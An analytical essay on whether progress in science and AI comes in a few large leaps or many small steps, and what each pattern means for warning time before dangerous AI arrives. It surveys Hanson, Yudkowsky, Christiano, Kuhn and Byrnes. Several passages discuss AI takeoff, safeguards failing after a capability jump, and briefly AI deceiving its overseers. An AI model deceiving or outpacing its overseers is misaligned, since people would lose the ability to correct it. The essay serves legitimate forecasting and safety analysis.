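# Lumpy and Smooth Conceptual Progress in Science, and What Each Implies for AI Warning Time

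## What lumpy and smooth progress mean

Progress is lumpy when a few large advances account for much of the total, and smooth when many small advances account for most of it, so that the total grows steadily. An advance here is one identifiable addition to knowledge or method, such as a paper's result, a patented invention or a new algorithm. People who study how science and technology advance disagree about whether progress is mostly lumpy or mostly smooth.

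In artificial intelligence, the disagreement affects when to prepare. If AI improves in leaps, safeguards may have to be ready before anyone sees a sign that they are needed, whereas steady improvement would let people watch what weaker systems do and respond. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the first view to early writers on AI safety, who thought all the work had to be done beforehand because the evidence would arrive too late to use. The post argues that this assumption now looks weaker. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

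### Two fields with the same total

Suppose two research fields each gain 100 units of progress over ten years. The smooth field makes 100 advances worth 1 unit each. The lumpy field makes one advance worth 60 units and forty worth 1 unit each. If each field lost its largest advance, the smooth one would have 99 units left and the lumpy one would have 40.

Real fields fall somewhere in between, and nobody has fixed the point at which a field becomes lumpy. *Lumpiness*, a page on a personal wiki, says it is unclear how uneven a distribution must be to count as lumpy. Part of the confusion arises because some people use the term comparatively. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether AI arrives in "unusually fewer larger packages" than other fields do. Someone can therefore accept that advances differ enormously in size in every field and still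 deny that AI is lumpy, meaning lumpier than normal. For planning safeguards, it seems more useful to ask how lumpy AI progress is in absolute terms, since a leap of ordinary size by the standards of chemistry could still outrun a safeguard.

### Size, timing and jumps in performance

Arguments about lumpiness often treat three measurements as one. The first is the size distribution of advances, meaning how much each contributes to the total. The second is the timing of the large advances, including the length of the gaps between them. The third is jumps in performance, where some measure of what people can do rises far above its earlier trend.

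Size and timing need separate treatment because advances with the same size distribution can arrive in a different order. Suppose the forty small advances in the lumpy field above arrive at four a year. If the 60-unit advance comes in the first year, the next nine years bring only small advances. If it comes in the tenth, a forecaster has nine years of evidence for a rate of 4 units a year and then sees 64 units in one year.

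*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such jumps in years of past progress. The paper is by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and it calls a jump above the extrapolated trend a discontinuity. In the late-arriving case, a jump of 60 units is a discontinuity of 15 years, because past progress was 4 units a year. This calculation assumes that the large advance takes full effect immediately, though such advances often take longer.

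The transformer, introduced in 2017, is a good example of a large idea with a gradual effect. It is the network design behind most current language models, and it displaced an older design, the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds and compared their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Their fitted curves put the ratio at about 77 for the training budgets of 2017 and, for an early form of the transformer, at 352 for those of 2023. The last figure is uncertain because, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, the extrapolation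 runs across some five orders of magnitude of compute. Still, it is clear enough that the benefit of this one idea grew over years as training budgets grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version, in which even a leap in algorithms yields no large gain in capability until developers have built up the compute to exploit it.

Penicillin is a similar case from older technology. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts it among the major scientific discoveries of the twentieth century but found no discontinuity that it caused.

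Small improvements can also add up to a sudden effect if they have to cross a threshold before they count. For eighty years passenger liners set the record for crossing the Atlantic, each slightly faster than the last. Aeroplanes were improving too, but a plane could not compete for the record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner of 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner. In Grace's reading, years of incremental gains in speed affected the record all at once, when planes could fly far enough to cross.

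AI Impacts doubts that thresholds of this sort produce jumps in the things people care about most. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times the old cost to reach that speed. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would hardly change even though muzzle speed jumped. This is a theoretical argument, and AI Impacts does not know how well the record supports it. It also depends on people knowing roughly where the threshold lies, which they may not for AI.

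The choice of measure alone can make a jump in progress appear or disappear. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares two popular measures of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, rises gradually in a nearly straight line. METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of task that a model can complete, curves upwards. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither measures capability in true units. If the time horizon did, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined. Scores can usually rank two models, but they can't show whether the gap between them is a large jump.

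### Heavy tails, in numbers

Three terms from statistics are used to describe how unequal advances are. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are far more common than under a bell curve. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. For a bell curve, the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) gives the chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the average as about 0.0014, or one in 700. Beyond six standard deviations, the chance is about one in a billion.

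A lognormal distribution is a skewed distribution in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Equal steps along that curve multiply the quantity instead of adding to it. For example, a field's median advance might be worth 10 units, with each standard deviation up the curve doubling that value to 20, then 40, then 80. About one advance in 700 would exceed 80. The values themselves would have an average of 12.7 units and a standard deviation of about 10. An advance six of these standard deviations above the average would be a one-in-a-billion event if the values followed a bell curve, but here about one advance in 470 is at least that large.

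A heavy tail alone does not make a field lumpy. In this imagined field, the top tenth of advances supplies only about 28 per cent of the total worth. If each step up multiplied an advance's worth by ten, the field would still be lognormal with a heavy tail, but it would look lumpy because the top tenth would supply about 85 per cent.

The tail index is a number that says how fast large values become rare. It belongs to power laws, in which each tenfold increase in size cuts the number of cases by the same factor. The lower the index, the more the largest values dominate. Take 1,000 advances of at least 1 unit each. With an index of 2, about ten of them exceed 10 units and probably none exceeds 100. With an index of 1, about a hundred exceed 10 units, ten exceed 100 and one exceeds 1,000. Each tenfold band then adds as much to the total as the band below it, and because the bands never run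 out, the theoretical average is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reserves the phrase "extremely heavy-tailed" for an index of 1 or less. In such a field the average of past advances never settles down, and the largest advance so far is a poor guide to how large the next could be. A lognormal distribution always has a finite average, however wide its spread, so it matters which curve a set of data really follows. (Some texts use the reciprocal of the index, in which case higher numbers mean heavier tails.)

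### Warning time and response time

Warning time is the time between the first evidence that would justify acting on a capability and the arrival of that capability. Response time is how long safety research or an institution takes to produce a working safeguard once it starts. A warning helps only when warning time exceeds response time.

Suppose testers see a model break into a toy computer network, and eighteen months later a model can break into a power grid. If grid operators need two years to replace their vulnerable software, they will be exposed for six months even if they start on the day of the test, and usually they will start later. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action, and says it is quite plausible that no warning will.

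A large jump does not always mean a short warning. The first intercontinental missile, tested in 1957, cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace explains that a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, and that rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds. Anyone following both trends could have forecast the jump. Smooth progress can still leave little time if it is fast. For example, a capability that doubles every few months gives little warning to an institution that needs two years to respond.

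Some safeguards that work before a jump may fail after it, as *takes on takeoff* notes. If they do, the earlier research will shorten response time by less than hoped.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) recounts a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI laboratories adopt common capability limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Such a rule suits smooth progress better than lumpy progress, because a big enough leap could carry a model past a limit in a single training run.

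### What makes an advance conceptual

An advance is conceptual when it changes how researchers frame a problem or what kind of solution they look for. The transformer is a conceptual advance on most accounts. Performance can also rise without a conceptual advance, for example when a developer spends more on training a transformer, buys more computers or applies the same methods more carefully.

The boundary between those two cases is blurry, and the standard way of measuring AI progress does little to clarify it. Researchers commonly ask how much less training compute a newer method needs to match an older result, and credit the saving to "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI considers the phrase a misnomer, because some of the saving comes from better training data. Its best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold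 to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the nearly six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply about a millionfold gain, which seems too large for the differences in their designs to explain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compare the effects of changes in model design and in training text from 2019 onwards. On what they call a naive interpretation of their result, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better extraction and selection of data. Most people would call that engineering, though training a second model to pick out useful text was once a new idea.

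Corrections are also hard to classify. In the early 2020s, developers followed a published rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Later work showed that the rule rested on misestimates, partly because the experiments behind it were small. It also showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets to this change. The change could be classed as a discovery or as the correction of a measurement.

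The effects of ideas and spending are also hard to separate when each multiplies the other. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold in one small comparison and perhaps 352-fold at 2023 scale, and there is no obvious rule for dividing credit for the difference between the idea and the spending on computers. Better performance also doesn't prove that anybody understands more. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI developers can optimise test scores directly, so capabilities have advanced faster than the concepts needed to explain them.

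### Three positions

Hanson and others hold that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements, in AI as elsewhere. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and those who agree with him hold that a few deep insights can produce most of the progress, and that AI may therefore gain abilities in leaps. On the mixed view, people spend long stretches improving the best existing solution one part at a time, between rare resets that replace the whole approach to a problem.

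## The case for many small advances

Hanson has argued since about 2008 that most progress comes from small advances. He and Yudkowsky shared a blog at the time and disagreed there about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Their exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In Yudkowsky's scenario, known as "foom", one AI system becomes powerful so quickly that nobody can do much about it once the process starts, so any safety work has to be done beforehand. Hanson thought this scenario was possible but that Yudkowsky and others overestimated its probability. He explained why at length in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts.

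### From locomotives to AI

Hanson begins with innovation in general, which he says consists mostly of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. His example is a chart of the best locomotive in service at each date from about 1800, measured by speed or energy efficiency. The line has some jumps, but the biggest make up a small part of the total rise. Hanson described the chart from memory and gave no figures, so it illustrates his claim but is weak evidence for it.

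He adds that a big insight usually needs many small ones to make it work. For example, a design for a high-pressure boiler is of little use until someone designs valves and joints that can withstand the pressure. Performance rises as engineers solve these smaller problems, which spreads the effect of the big idea over years.

Hanson expects AI to follow the same pattern because he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, most of them specialised. He says that in schools, companies and whole countries, most of the value of what people know lies in specific skills rather than the most general ones. Finding one part of intelligence would be a big advance if there were only ten, but hardly any single discovery can matter much if there are 100,000. He reads research on human origins in a similar way: human brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzee brains, and modest improvements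 in imitation, motor control and speech allowed people to accumulate culture. This example also supports the case for abrupt progress, though, because on Hanson's own account those improvements crossed a threshold, after which human progress sped up sharply.

If advances in AI are small, no team can get far ahead by finding one. Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but he expects many systems around the world to share in it. This argument also assumes that ideas spread between teams, because a team could build a long lead from many small improvements that it kept secret.

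Small steps also give people a chance to see problems before they become severe. Hanson compares AI with cars. Each car crash is local and kills few people, so engineers could wait for real crashes before deciding how to prevent them. He accepts that engineers sometimes study failures that have never happened, such as when they use a nuclear plant's plans to work out what would happen if a particular pipe burst, but they do this with a concrete design. Working on AI risk long before such designs exist seems to him like asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction.

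Smooth innovation across the whole economy is weak evidence that progress in AI will be smooth. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson argues that innovation is smooth on the largest scales because it consists of many small and fairly independent lumps, so he is sceptical of scenarios that need very lumpy innovation in any particular technology. But adding up many independent fields gives a smooth total even if each field is lumpy. If a hundred industries each leapt forward once a century, at unrelated times, the economy would average about one leap a year. Evidence about single technologies is therefore more useful for judging AI. Hanson also makes an exception for meta-innovation, meaning improvements in how people innovate, which he thinks has been very lumpy. AI that does research would seem to fall under it.

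### Rayon and petrol

By the 1960s, economists had measured the effects of small improvements within single industries. DuPont gave Samuel Hollander free access to thirty years of detailed cost data from several of its plants making rayon, a synthetic fibre. He found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the rise in productivity. Economists usually cite the study for its finding that minor technical changes together mattered more than major ones.

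Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, studied nine commercial processes for "cracking" heavy oil, or splitting its large molecules into smaller ones to make petrol. Companies introduced these processes between 1913 and 1950. Enos divided the history of each into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant, and the beta phase covers all later improvement, including larger units, advances borrowed from other industries and greater skill in running the plant.

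Enos then compared what four of these processes consumed at the end of each phase. The table shows the labour and raw material refiners needed to make enough petrol for 100,000 ton-miles of transport.

| Process and date | Stage | Labour (man-hours) | Raw material (thousand gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, 1913 | First plant | 56.0 | 13.6 |
| Burton, 1922 | After improvement | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Tube and Tank, 1922 | First plant | 12.3 | 8.9 |
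| Tube and Tank, 1938 | After improvement | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Houdry, 1938 | First plant | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Fluid, 1942 | First plant | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Fluid, 1955 | Partly improved | 0.4 | 3.5 |

Labour fell 140-fold over the whole period. Improvements to the Burton, Tube and Tank, and Fluid processes together account for a factor of about 34. Changes of process account for the remaining factor of about four, which includes any improvements to the Houdry process, because Enos had no later figures for it. Two of the new processes initially needed more labour than the mature ones they replaced. Improvements to existing processes account for nearly all of the fourfold saving in raw material. For capital, improvement and replacement contributed about equally, but Enos gives capital in current dollars, so inflation may distort the comparison.

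The Fluid process, which passes oil through a bed of powdered catalyst, shows how slowly a large idea can pay off. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* reports that in 1942 it was no more profitable to run than its rivals. It reached its potential through fifty years of improvements, none of which equalled the original concept in genius. There were also long delays before commercial use. The median time from invention to first commercial plant was 11 years in Enos's sample of cracking inventions, and the average delay for 35 products and processes from other industries was 13.6 years. These delays fit Hanson's point about complementary work, but Enos warns that his choice of which invention to count as the origin of each process was "quite arbitrary".

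The figures don't show that refiners could have done without the big inventions. They had to shut down the Burton process every day or so to clean it, and the next generation of processes removed that limit by running continuously. Landau and Rosenberg, in *Innovation in the Chemical Processing Industries*, agree that small improvements are immensely important in total, but argue that a major innovation must first give engineers something to improve. If so, Enos credits improvement with savings that depended on the new process. Some of the savings also came from building bigger plants. Landau and Rosenberg cite a chemical engineers' rule of thumb that capital costs rise by only 60 per cent of the increase in a plant's capacity. The gradual fall in what refiners consumed supports Hanson better, because someone watching the industry for signs of change would have seen it, however one divides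 the credit.

### Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technologies, makes a different argument against lumps. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many separate services, such as translating text, testing software or monitoring other systems, often from competing firms. Each would have a task so narrow that pursuing it would not threaten anyone. Learning a new task would also be a separate service from performing it.

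In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson points out that Drexler's argument is about the lumpiness of tasks, whereas his own is about the lumpiness of innovation. A lumpy service performs a wide range of tasks that would cost much more to perform separately. Either kind of lumpiness can occur without the other. Tasks would be lumpy and innovation smooth if one AI system could do every job in an office but improved by only 1 per cent a month. Conversely, a single new algorithm could double the ability of a thousand narrow services in a week.

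Drexler's critics doubt that narrow services would remain competitive. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained to do a whole job at once overtook systems assembled from separate parts. He expects services to come first because they need less computing power, but he expects a single general agent to later outperform them at most tasks. Peter McCluskey, another reader of Drexler's report, considers a project to cure cancer in which people check each part of the work before AI services carry it out. The checks might delay the cure by hours to months, which could tempt someone to use a single agent instead.

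Hanson replies with an analogy to firms. Most scholars now reject Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies, though many people still find it plausible. Scholars reject it because making something inside a firm is better than buying it only under certain conditions, such as when the work needs tight coordination with the firm's main decisions. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and Hanson expects similar limits on AI services.

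So far the evidence on tasks seems to favour Shah. A single language model now translates, writes software and answers medical questions, tasks that once needed separate programs. This is compatible with smooth innovation, but it means a safety flaw in one model can affect many kinds of work at once.

### The citation test

In 2018 Hanson proposed checking whether AI innovation is unusually lumpy by looking at citations rather than at single striking systems such as AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if machine learning advances in unusually large lumps, a few papers should receive a larger share of its citations than in other fields.

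Earlier research on citations had supplied a baseline for the test. In most disciplines, citation counts follow the same curve after dividing each paper's count by the average for its field and year. For example, a mathematics paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 10 would score 3, and so would a biology paper with 120 citations in a field that averages 40. Roughly the same share of papers in each field would score above 3. Hanson predicted that citations in recent machine learning would not be distributed much more unequally than in this common pattern.

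He also described how the opposite view could still be true despite such a result. Citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the three best papers in one field are worth 100, 10 and 5 units, and the three best in another are worth 12, 11 and 10. If researchers cite papers by rank alone, the two fields will have identical citation patterns even though only the first is lumpy. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence before accepting it.

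The objection seems more serious than Hanson allowed. By 2019 he had noted that even mathematics, whose core results he considers very powerful, has the same citation distribution as every other field. A measure that is the same in every field may reflect how academics cite more than how their fields advance. Hanson suggested that patent values might be more directly relevant.

In the interview Hanson proposed another test. Researchers could build AI systems with different architectures, vary how much effort goes into each, and measure how much of the difference in performance comes from the architecture. If a better architecture improved performance by 10 per cent, it would hardly affect when powerful AI arrives. If it improved performance by a factor of 10 or 100, one team could suddenly pull far ahead. The comparison of transformers with LSTMs by Gundlach and colleagues comes close to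 this experiment, and most of its ratios are large enough to matter by Hanson's standard. But the transformer's advantage grew only over years, and its inventors had published the design, so other teams could use it too.

### Christiano's argument from competition

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also expects AI to develop without a sudden leap, but his reasoning doesn't depend on whether innovations are small. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the thing itself. If many people want the thing, and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will probably build the worse version first. An AI slightly less capable than an extremely intelligent one would already transform the world, so the final step would add less than it now seems to.

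Competition makes progress through many small advances plausible. A company could appear to leap ahead if its managers had ignored obvious ways to increase profits for years and then adopted them all at once, but normally a rival would have adopted them first.

Christiano turned the argument into a prediction about economic growth, summarised in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. World output currently doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double within four years before it starts doubling within a single year. Annual growth would therefore rise from about 3 per cent to about 19 per cent before it reached 100 per cent. He calls this a "slow takeoff", though even 19 per cent would be far above historical rates.

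The same essay supports the argument with a chart of British output over the centuries, in which the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve. But national output combines many industries, so the chart can't show whether output jumped in any one of them.

The argument depends on people wanting the early, worse versions of a technology. Early aeroplanes could not cross the Atlantic, but they were useful for shorter flights, so buyers paid for better ones and anybody could watch them improve. The first nuclear bomb fits the argument less well, because none of the improvements behind it produced an explosion on its own, and together they produced one equal to roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. Hanson himself counts nuclear weapons among the exceptions to his rule. AI mostly resembles the aeroplane, since developers sell each generation of models while they work on the next.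 The argument is less reassuring about abilities that nobody is trying to sell, such as deceiving the people who oversee a system, because no company is competing to offer a weaker version.

### A century or more

Hanson concluded in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. AI researchers usually gave dates 40 or 50 years off, but he didn't trust answers to such an abstract question. In one survey, researchers who were asked when most people would lose their jobs gave dates about twice as distant as those who were asked when computers would be able to do nearly everything. Hanson preferred to ask people with 20 years' experience how far their own area had come toward human-level ability in that time. An answer of "a tenth of the way" would imply another 180 years at the same pace.

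He therefore thought it was too early for a large effort on AI risk. Money saved now would buy more later, when people would also know more about the problem, and repeated false alarms might leave the public unwilling to listen to a real one. He still wanted someone to keep asking whether the time had come, and thought that 100 people, or even 10, might be enough to think about such problems in the abstract.

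Smoothness supports only some of this. If progress is smooth, no team should leap far ahead, and weaker systems should reveal problems before stronger ones arrive. The arrival date should also vary little around its expected value, perhaps by 10 per cent either way in Hanson's illustration, whereas a single decisive leap could come in any year. But smoothness doesn't imply any particular expected date. The estimate of a century came from assuming that the field would keep its past pace, and a series of small advances can also speed up. Hanson acknowledged that past experience would stop being a guide if the problems, tools, people or incentives changed.

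As of late 2026, the forecast of a century looks far too long. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. They don't yet match people at every kind of work, so the forecast hasn't been shown to be wrong, but few people who follow the field would still defend it.

Hanson's advice to delay AI safety research depended on powerful AI being far off. He argued that the field would be ready long before anyone needed it, and that researchers working on specific dangers had no concrete systems to examine. Researchers can now examine systems that millions of people use. Hanson's rule was to build a field just before people need it, and with powerful AI perhaps only years away, following that rule means doing the work now.

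## The case for a few decisive leaps

The opposing view is that a few conceptual changes account for most progress, and that later small improvements mainly deliver gains those changes made possible. People who hold this view about AI expect the decisive idea to look unimportant until shortly before it matters.

### Kuhn's revolutions

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the leaps their familiar name in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He held that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", extending a shared framework he called a paradigm. They learn from the paradigm which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Sometimes they meet an anomaly, a result that the paradigm can't account for. They usually put it aside, and they are usually right to, because most anomalies turn out to have an ordinary explanation. If serious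 anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. A revolution follows when they replace the paradigm with an incompatible one.

Wray (2007), in *Kuhnian revolutions revisited*, uses the word "planet" to illustrate the incompatibility between old and new conceptual schemes. Astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition used it for stars that wander across the sky, which excluded the Earth, while Copernicus used it for bodies that circle the Sun, including the Earth. More careful measurement within the old scheme would not have produced the new one.

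Kuhn thought that normal science made up the overwhelming majority of basic research, but he never estimated what share of progress came from revolutions. The philosopher John Watkins replied that a rare, path-breaking idea can matter far more than something that goes on all the time. People who expect decisive leaps in AI make the same judgement.

Stephen Toulmin, writing in the same volume as Watkins, Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), questioned whether scientific revolutions were as sharp as Kuhn suggested. He compared Kuhn with the geologist Georges Cuvier, who attributed breaks in the fossil record to catastrophes too violent to have natural causes. As evidence came in, Cuvier's successor Louis Agassiz had to assume more and smaller catastrophes, until they looked like ordinary geology. Toulmin expected scientific revolutions to shrink in the same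 way, into a series of changes that differ only in degree. He also pointed out that many physicists whose careers ran from 1890 to 1930 had moved from Newton's physics to Einstein's and could give their reasons afterwards, which is hard to explain if the two sides could not understand each other.

Kuhn answered that geologists had found natural causes for catastrophes but still distinguished them from gradual change, since nobody treats a tidal wave as a special case of erosion. He accepted that a change can be revolutionary for one group and not for another. The discovery of oxygen overturned chemists' ideas, but most mathematical astronomers could simply add it to the list of known gases. He proposed judging whether a change is revolutionary by its effect on small research communities, often of about a hundred people.

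Toulmin's objection that scientific changes differ only in degree weakens Kuhn's two categories more than it weakens the case for lumpy progress. Earthquakes also differ only in degree, yet a few of them release most of the energy. Scientific advances could likewise vary continuously in size, with a few accounting for most of the progress.

On Kuhn's account, a crisis comes before each scientific revolution, which would give some warning. But Wray cites two critics who found important discoveries that no crisis preceded. Ernan McMullin observed that no troubling anomalies came before the discovery of X-rays, and Alexander Bird observed that the discovery of DNA's structure did not come out of a crisis, though it created major new fields. On the other hand, large ideas may take longer to form than Kuhn allowed. He wrote that a new paradigm can emerge "all at once, sometimes in the middle of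 the night", but Watkins thought it takes years to develop an idea far enough to challenge an established one. His example was the inverse-square law, a central part of Newton's theory of gravity. The physicist Pierre Duhem had traced the law back through Hooke, Kepler and Copernicus to Aristotle, though such predecessors are much easier to identify in hindsight.

### A few deep insights

Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may depend on a small number of insights into how to learn and reason. A machine that lacks one of them could then look unimpressive until somebody adds it.

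Whether a single insight produces a leap in ability depends on how it combines with the others. Suppose a general reasoner needs five components. If their contributions add up equally, a system with four of them has 80 per cent of the full ability, and the fifth makes a modest difference. If the contributions multiply, a missing component counts as zero, so a system with four has no general ability. Researchers could spend decades on those four with few visible results, and a forecaster who judged by results would see no reason to expect much from the fifth. Less drastically, a missing component might cut ability by 90 per cent, in which case adding it would bring a tenfold gain.

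Yudkowsky's most frequently cited evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Evolution had little time to separate the two species, yet only humans invented farming, science and spacecraft. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalls telling Hanson that humans seemed to have an improvement in the brain's overall design that mattered a lot. Hanson replied that modest changes had let people accumulate culture, and that this was a one-time gain.

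Both explanations hold that a small change in the brain led to an enormous difference in ability, but they disagree about how. The timing favours Hanson. People with brains much like ours appeared roughly 300,000 years ago and began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so a better brain did not bring quick results by itself. But AI may not face the same delay. Early humans had to discover everything for themselves and pass it on by speech, whereas developers can train a language model in months on a large share of everything people have written. If culture made the difference, AI systems can have most of it from the start.

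Hanson told AI Impacts that important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would give him reason to revise his view of intelligence.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from games between human experts, and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and started with only the rules. It searched ahead from each position to find better moves than its network had first suggested. Training then adjusted the network to suggest those moves without searching, which made the next round of searching stronger. After three days the program played better than any human, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo.

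Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, who had argued that accumulated knowledge and specialised parts matter more than architecture. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, and the program had improved. One laboratory had also succeeded with a fairly simple design, although Hanson expected AI developers to depend on components from many other companies, which would stop any one of them from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky also stressed that within about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human. He had expected gains that fast to require an AI that improves itself, but AlphaGo Zero had not needed to do that.

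He conceded that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs by playing itself. Most useful work is different, since a program can't, for example, find out whether a medicine is safe by playing against itself.

In his first reply, Hanson agreed that architecture can matter a great deal for a specific tool. He counted AlphaGo Zero as a new member of a family of simple, general tools that already included methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data. But he thought that AI able to do most jobs would need complicated combinations of many such tools. Its range of skills would be more like a nation's than a single product's, and one innovation rarely changes a nation's output by much. He therefore saw AlphaGo Zero as little evidence about whether some final tool would put its inventors far ahead of everyone else.

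His second reply was that one large advance in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how AI advances in general vary in size, just as one unusually large earthquake shouldn't much change the estimate for earthquakes. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. In 2019 he added that AlphaGo did look out of line with smooth progress, but not with the lumpiness of the previous 70 years of computing.

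Whether Hanson is right about a single large advance depends on how sure one already is about the tail of the size distribution. Suppose an observer has followed 100 advances in a field, each worth at least 1 unit. She thinks their sizes follow a power law, with a 90 per cent chance that the tail index is 2 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1, at which the largest advances dominate. The probability that an advance exceeds 100 units is 1 in 10,000 if the index is 2 and 1 in 100 if it is 1. The table shows how she should revise her 10 per cent after counting the advances above 100 units.

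| Advances above 100 units | Chance if the index is 2 | Chance if the index is 1 | Revised belief in an index of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| One | 1% | 37% | 81% |
| Two | 0.005% | 18% | 99.8% |

One extreme advance is enough to change her mind, and a second makes her nearly certain. Hanson is therefore right that two would be stronger evidence, but wrong to suggest that one is weak evidence for somebody in her position. If she had started with a belief of 1 in 1,000, one such advance would raise it to only about 4 per cent. Hanson's earthquake comparison fits that case better, because seismologists can estimate the tail from long records. In 2017 nobody had a comparable record for AI, and much of Hanson's evidence came from other fields.

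The observer also has to count every advance she might have noticed. If she picked out AlphaGo Zero as the most striking of 10,000 advances across computing, she should expect about one advance above 100 units if the index is 2, and about a hundred if it is 1. Finding only one should make her more confident that the tail is thin. This is close to Hanson's point about the previous 70 years, and a better argument than the one about earthquakes.

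All of this assumes that AlphaGo Zero was an extreme advance, which Hanson denies in his first reply. It was clearly an extreme advance in Go, but nobody could measure whether it was worth 100 units or 5 as a step towards doing most human work. The program should probably have moved an uncertain person some way towards Yudkowsky's view, mainly because it showed that a simple design could replace a large body of human knowledge in at least one difficult field.

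### Byrnes's undiscovered method

Language models later supported one part of Yudkowsky's position and weakened another. He has said he was surprised by how little architectural complexity they needed to become general. But they improved over years as developers scaled up known methods. He came to think it more plausible that AI could spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence (AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field).

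Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, still expects a sudden leap. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a brain-like method will reach superintelligence. He also says he believes language models never will, but he doesn't defend that claim there.

Byrnes's evidence for the second is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units and, in his view, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. With this one design, humans learned to farm, run companies and fly to the Moon, though evolution had selected it for none of those tasks. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful and fairly simple learning method remains to be found.

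He expects the method to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train a system to human level, with about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to try it.

Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also the longest he expects the transition to take. At the short end, a single training run might be enough. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast based on language models, in which he says the same transition takes millions of person-years.

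Byrnes expects such a short gap because the two kinds of system learn differently. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text, so it becomes useful early but, he thinks, struggles to go far beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work out its own understanding, as AlphaGo Zero did. Until it was nearly finished, it would do nothing that language models can't already do, and few people would pay attention to it. Once it could match human understanding, nothing in particular would stop it from going further. Byrnes thinks superintelligence is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, though he says nobody knows.

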